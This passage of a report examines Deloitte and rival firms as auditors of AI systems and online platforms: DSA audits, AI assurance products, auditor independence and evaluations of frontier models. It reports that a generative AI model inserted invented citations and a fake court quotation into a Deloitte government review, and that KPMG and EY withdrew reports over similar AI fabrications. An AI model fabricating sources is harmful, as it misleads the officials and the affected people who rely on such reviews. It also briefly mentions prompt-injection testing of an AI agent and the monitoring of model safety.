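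The reports still contain useful evidence. Deloitte found that a large client had not met three requirements, declined to reach a conclusion on five more and published its reasons. In the Bing audit, it did not measure how accurately the moderation tools worked or how the recommenders affected users.

### The Australian welfare review

Deloitte's best-known failure in this field came from a review outside the DSA. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000 to carry out an "independent assurance review" of the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework consists of rules and the IT system that applies them. Under these rules, jobseekers can lose welfare payments if they miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations.

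The department published the report in mid-2025. Deloitte had found defects in the system and could not always trace its rules back to the legislation they were supposed to carry out. These findings were serious because the system could stop people's payments.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department released a corrected version in October 2025, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

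The department said the corrections did not change the substance of the review or its recommendations. Rudge disagreed, arguing that readers could not trust recommendations based on flawed and originally undisclosed methods. Despite the false references, Deloitte may still be right about the defects, which it could have established by examining the system and its records. However, its quality checks missed errors that outside readers could find by looking up the sources, and those readers have no comparable way to check what Deloitte found inside the system.

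## How does Deloitte compare with other AI auditors, and how independent is it?

Three of the Big Four, Deloitte, EY and PwC, told the Financial Times in June 2025 that they planned new AI assurance services. Kissin (2025), in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, compared the plans with the firms' earlier success in selling assurance on companies' environmental and social figures. Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, called AI assurance "critical" to the adoption of AI, but Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, said neither EY nor its Big Four rivals were ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. Models change over time and may not respond the same way twice, and an auditor could face large claims if a product it had approved went wrong.

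No Big Four firm appears to have published an opinion of that kind since. The firms have instead begun offering opinions on the controls around AI systems. Private opinions on a model's performance may exist, because many assurance reports go only to a client's customers.

### What the Big Four sell and sign

PwC (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" in the United States the day after the Financial Times article. PwC UK (2025) followed in July with formal assurance over clients' "relevant AI controls", under standards such as the IAASB's. PwC UK treats tests of a model's accuracy, fairness and robustness as advisory work. If a lender bought both services, outsiders could rely on the conclusion about the lender's controls over its model, but only the lender would receive the fairness results.

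PwC's US firm uses broader wording. Its *Building trust in your AI systems* offers an "AI Risk Report" under the standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, as evidence that AI systems produce "consistent, reliable outcomes". A buyer would have to read the criteria in a report to learn whether PwC tested those outcomes or only the controls meant to produce them.

KPMG's UK firm takes a similar approach. Its *Reimagining Controls Assurance with AI* (2026) introduces a reasonable-assurance opinion on a client's AI governance and controls. The firm starts with a SOC 2 report and adds control objectives from its own Trusted AI framework. KPMG says its clients' customers increasingly ask how they can know that the AI works properly, but an opinion on controls only partly answers that question.

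KPMG's US firm also tests models directly. Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, lists statistical testing and model validation among its services, and lists formal attestation separately. Compact argues that auditors can give assurance on opaque models without waiting for an agreed standard. It illustrates a KPMG method with an invented loan-scoring app. The auditor reviews how the lender governs and develops the app, then feeds it difficult inputs, checks whether its outputs are consistent and measures bias. The auditor can run these tests without seeing inside the model, but they do not remove Morgan's concerns about later changes and liability.

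EY also promotes independent assurance. *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026) recommends it to companies alongside governance, controls and board oversight. EY's best-documented opinions in this field are in its DSA audits.

| | AI services | Formal opinions | First 19 DSA audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Governance advice, model validation, control redesign, third-party reporting | DSA compliance; SOC reports | At least 4 |
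| EY | Governance and assurance | DSA compliance | At most 13 together with KPMG |
| KPMG | Model testing and validation, assurance on AI controls | DSA compliance; AI governance and controls | At most 13 together with EY |
| PwC | Model testing and advice, assurance on AI controls | AI controls; "AI Risk Report" | None |

The DSA figures come from two accounts of the 2024 round. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, names the other two auditors as FTI Consulting, for X, and Holistic AI, for Wikipedia, so PwC did none. Besides Bing, LinkedIn and Zalando, Albert names Deloitte as the auditor of Booking.com, so Deloitte did at least four of the 19 audits (21%).

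Deloitte's Australian review is not the only Big Four report with false references. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, examined an October 2025 KPMG report on customer experience and judged 40 of its 45 citation titles to be fake, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. KPMG withdrew the report. People Matters reported that EY had withdrawn a study of loyalty programmes a month earlier over similar concerns. Deloitte's failure was more serious for a buyer of assurance, because a government department had paid it for an assurance review of a system that affects people's income, whereas KPMG and EY had published research to promote their expertise.

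### Specialist auditors and evaluators

Specialist auditors differ from the Big Four partly in method and partly in how they get access. In DSA audits, however, every auditor has the same access. Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit* reproduces the rule that a platform must give its auditor all relevant data, let it into its premises and answer its questions.

Holistic AI's *Independent Audit under the Digital Services Act* describes a method that combines law, policy, machine learning and AI ethics. Holistic AI's client, Wikipedia, was the only service to avoid a negative overall opinion in 2024. By contrast, FTI, which audited X, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the handling of systemic risk. Wikipedia and X are too different for these results to show whether specialists are stricter than large firms.

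FTI's reasoning is more informative. X left some borderline posts online but limited their spread, and it counted this policy only as a safeguard. FTI expected X to consider whether the policy also created risks. X also claimed to have assessed its data-related risks separately but did not produce the assessment. Deloitte's check of Bing's risk assessment was more procedural. But FTI was not strict on every point. Scott notes that FTI found X compliant on giving researchers access to public data, although the European Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

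Bias auditors usually answer a narrower question. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. The city sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. An auditor who works from the employer's or vendor's records also relies on those records being complete.

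BABL AI, a specialist in AI audits, wants AI auditors to adopt more of the accountants' discipline. Its paper *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends ISAE 3000 as a base, with additions for AI because the standard is an imperfect match. ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, starts with the groups of people a system affects and asks how it might fail each one. This approach can reveal harms that comparing selection rates would miss, but its results are harder to compare across companies.

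METR, a non-profit organisation, tests what the most advanced models can do, for example by giving them long software tasks and comparing the results with the time skilled people need. These tests measure a model's behaviour directly, which an opinion on controls does not. But unlike a DSA auditor, METR has no legal right of entry and relies on developers for access to unreleased models and internal information. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that advanced models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

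Deloitte does some frontier testing of its own. In 2024 it acquired the business of Gryphon Scientific, a US biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model describes questions created with Gryphon about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in published papers. They were meant to test whether a model could help a non-expert past the obstacles to making a biological weapon. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 names Deloitte and two other organisations as developers of long virology tasks for the model. Deloitte contributed expertise to these tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety assessments and published the conclusions. Deloitte did not issue a formal opinion on either model.

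### Where the demand comes from

The DSA creates direct demand for outside audits because it requires the largest platforms to buy one every year. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, creates less demand. Its bans on some uses applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

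The Act requires providers to check that a high-risk system meets the rules before it goes on sale or into use. This check is called a conformity assessment. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider can do it itself. Where the Act requires an outside body, that body must be officially designated, so an ordinary assurance report from Deloitte would not be enough. Deloitte is more likely to gain from companies that want help with their own assessments.

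Much of the remaining demand is voluntary. KPMG cites a UK government forecast that the country's AI assurance market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035, but acknowledges that no prescriptive UK rules require outside assurance. Kissin reports that AI developers themselves supply most of the UK's existing AI assurance.

In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the underlying White House accord does not define who may do the work or what independence requires. Desai runs Schellman, a rival assessment firm that would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the gap matters to any buyer because two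 companies could keep the same pledge with very different audits.

### Who pays, and what else does Deloitte sell?

In nearly all of this work, the client chooses and pays the auditor. Deloitte also sells AI advice, so it could judge controls it helped design, which accountants call a self-review threat. For example, Deloitte might redesign a bank's controls over its loan model and then give investors an opinion on them.

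Commercial alliances also give Deloitte an interest in AI developers it might audit. In October 2025 Deloitte and Anthropic announced an expanded alliance to make Anthropic's Claude available to Deloitte's staff worldwide. Its competitors have made similar deals. KPMG (2026) announced a global alliance with Anthropic covering 276,000 people, and TechIntelPro's *PwC and Anthropic expand alliance for enterprise AI operations* describes a PwC finance business built around Claude. If Anthropic chose any of these three firms as its safety auditor, the firm would be assessing a company whose product it uses and helps to sell. Deloitte would also be reviewing its own work if the audit covered biosecurity tests it had helped to create.

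Professional ethics rules are the main general safeguard of Deloitte's independence. They require accountants to identify threats to their independence before accepting assurance work, and to decline the work if they cannot reduce them to an acceptable level. The firm makes that judgement first, and outsiders may never see the reasoning. The rules do not stop Deloitte from advising one company and auditing another.

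The DSA is more specific. An auditor must not have sold the platform, or any company connected to it, non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit begins, and must promise not to sell them for 12 months after it ends. No auditor may audit the same service for more than ten years in a row, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Each report must contain a declaration of interests, so Deloitte had to provide one for Bing. Regulators can check the declaration, but it is the auditor's own account.

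These limits would still allow Deloitte to sell a platform unrelated services or advise a competitor on the same rules. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* offers platforms an analysis of all 19 first-round reports to guide their compliance work. The analysis uses published documents and does not suggest a breach, but it shows Deloitte seeking advisory clients in a market where it also audits.

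Deloitte has also audited Microsoft's financial accounts since 1983, which the DSA's ban on non-audit services does not prevent. This gives Deloitte more to lose if it upsets Microsoft, although US securities rules also restrict what else it may sell to a company whose accounts it audits. Deloitte still made unfavourable findings about Bing in 2024, and Microsoft kept the firm for the following year.

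### Can a client replace a critical auditor?

X changed auditors after a critical report from FTI. It declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's continuing investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired BDO for the next audit. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry body that advises auditors, in many cases, not to judge obligations that the Commission is already investigating. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, BDO therefore gave no conclusion on ten provisions, including the systemic-risk duties on which FTI had been negative. It gave 51 positive conclusions, some with comments, and for another 14 provisions it checked only the design of X's processes because no relevant event had occurred. BDO still labelled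 its overall opinion negative, but wrote that it would have been "Positive with comments" without the ten.

Albert interprets the switch as X choosing an auditor it could expect to hold back. X's motive is hard to prove, but the switch clearly led to a second report that contains no judgement on the most disputed duties. The Commission still fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules.

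Deloitte is a member of the same industry group. Only AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on systemic risk in 2024 because of open investigations, and none was a known Deloitte client. Deloitte's published record therefore doesn't show whether it would follow the guidance, but a platform under investigation could reasonably expect it to.

The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. That is a good reason to qualify a conclusion but a weaker reason to withhold one, since auditors have their own access to the platform and FTI reached conclusions with it.

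### The case for large firms

A large accounting firm has assets and a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason to be careful. Morgan's remarks suggest that liability influences what the firms will sign. But liability can also make them sign less, and their contracts limit who can claim against them. For example, BDO accepts responsibility for its report only to X, as far as the law allows, so a user harmed by the platform would struggle to hold BDO liable.

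Large firms also have formal quality systems and outside inspectors. Cohn (2026) reports better inspection results for the six largest US audit firms, including Deloitte, in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. However, the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects audits of financial accounts, not AI assurance reports. A quality system also doesn't guarantee good conduct. According to Albert, the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 over faked audit evidence in work unrelated to X.

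The firms' strongest advantage is their experience auditing controls. They know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures for a whole year, and they report failures even when the client is paying them. KPMG analysed more than 180 controls reports and found that auditors had qualified 15% of them, mostly because clients lacked evidence of approvals and reviews. The same skills would help an auditor check whether an AI developer ran the safety tests it promised.

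Judging the quality of those tests takes different expertise, and some newer services combine both kinds. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of the agent. KPMG has put one of its own agents through AIUC's certification. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests, including prompt injection attacks, and CFO Dive quotes KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli as saying the certificate does not eliminate risk. Quarterly retesting partly addresses Morgan's objection that models change after an audit, but a developer can still release a new version the day after a test.
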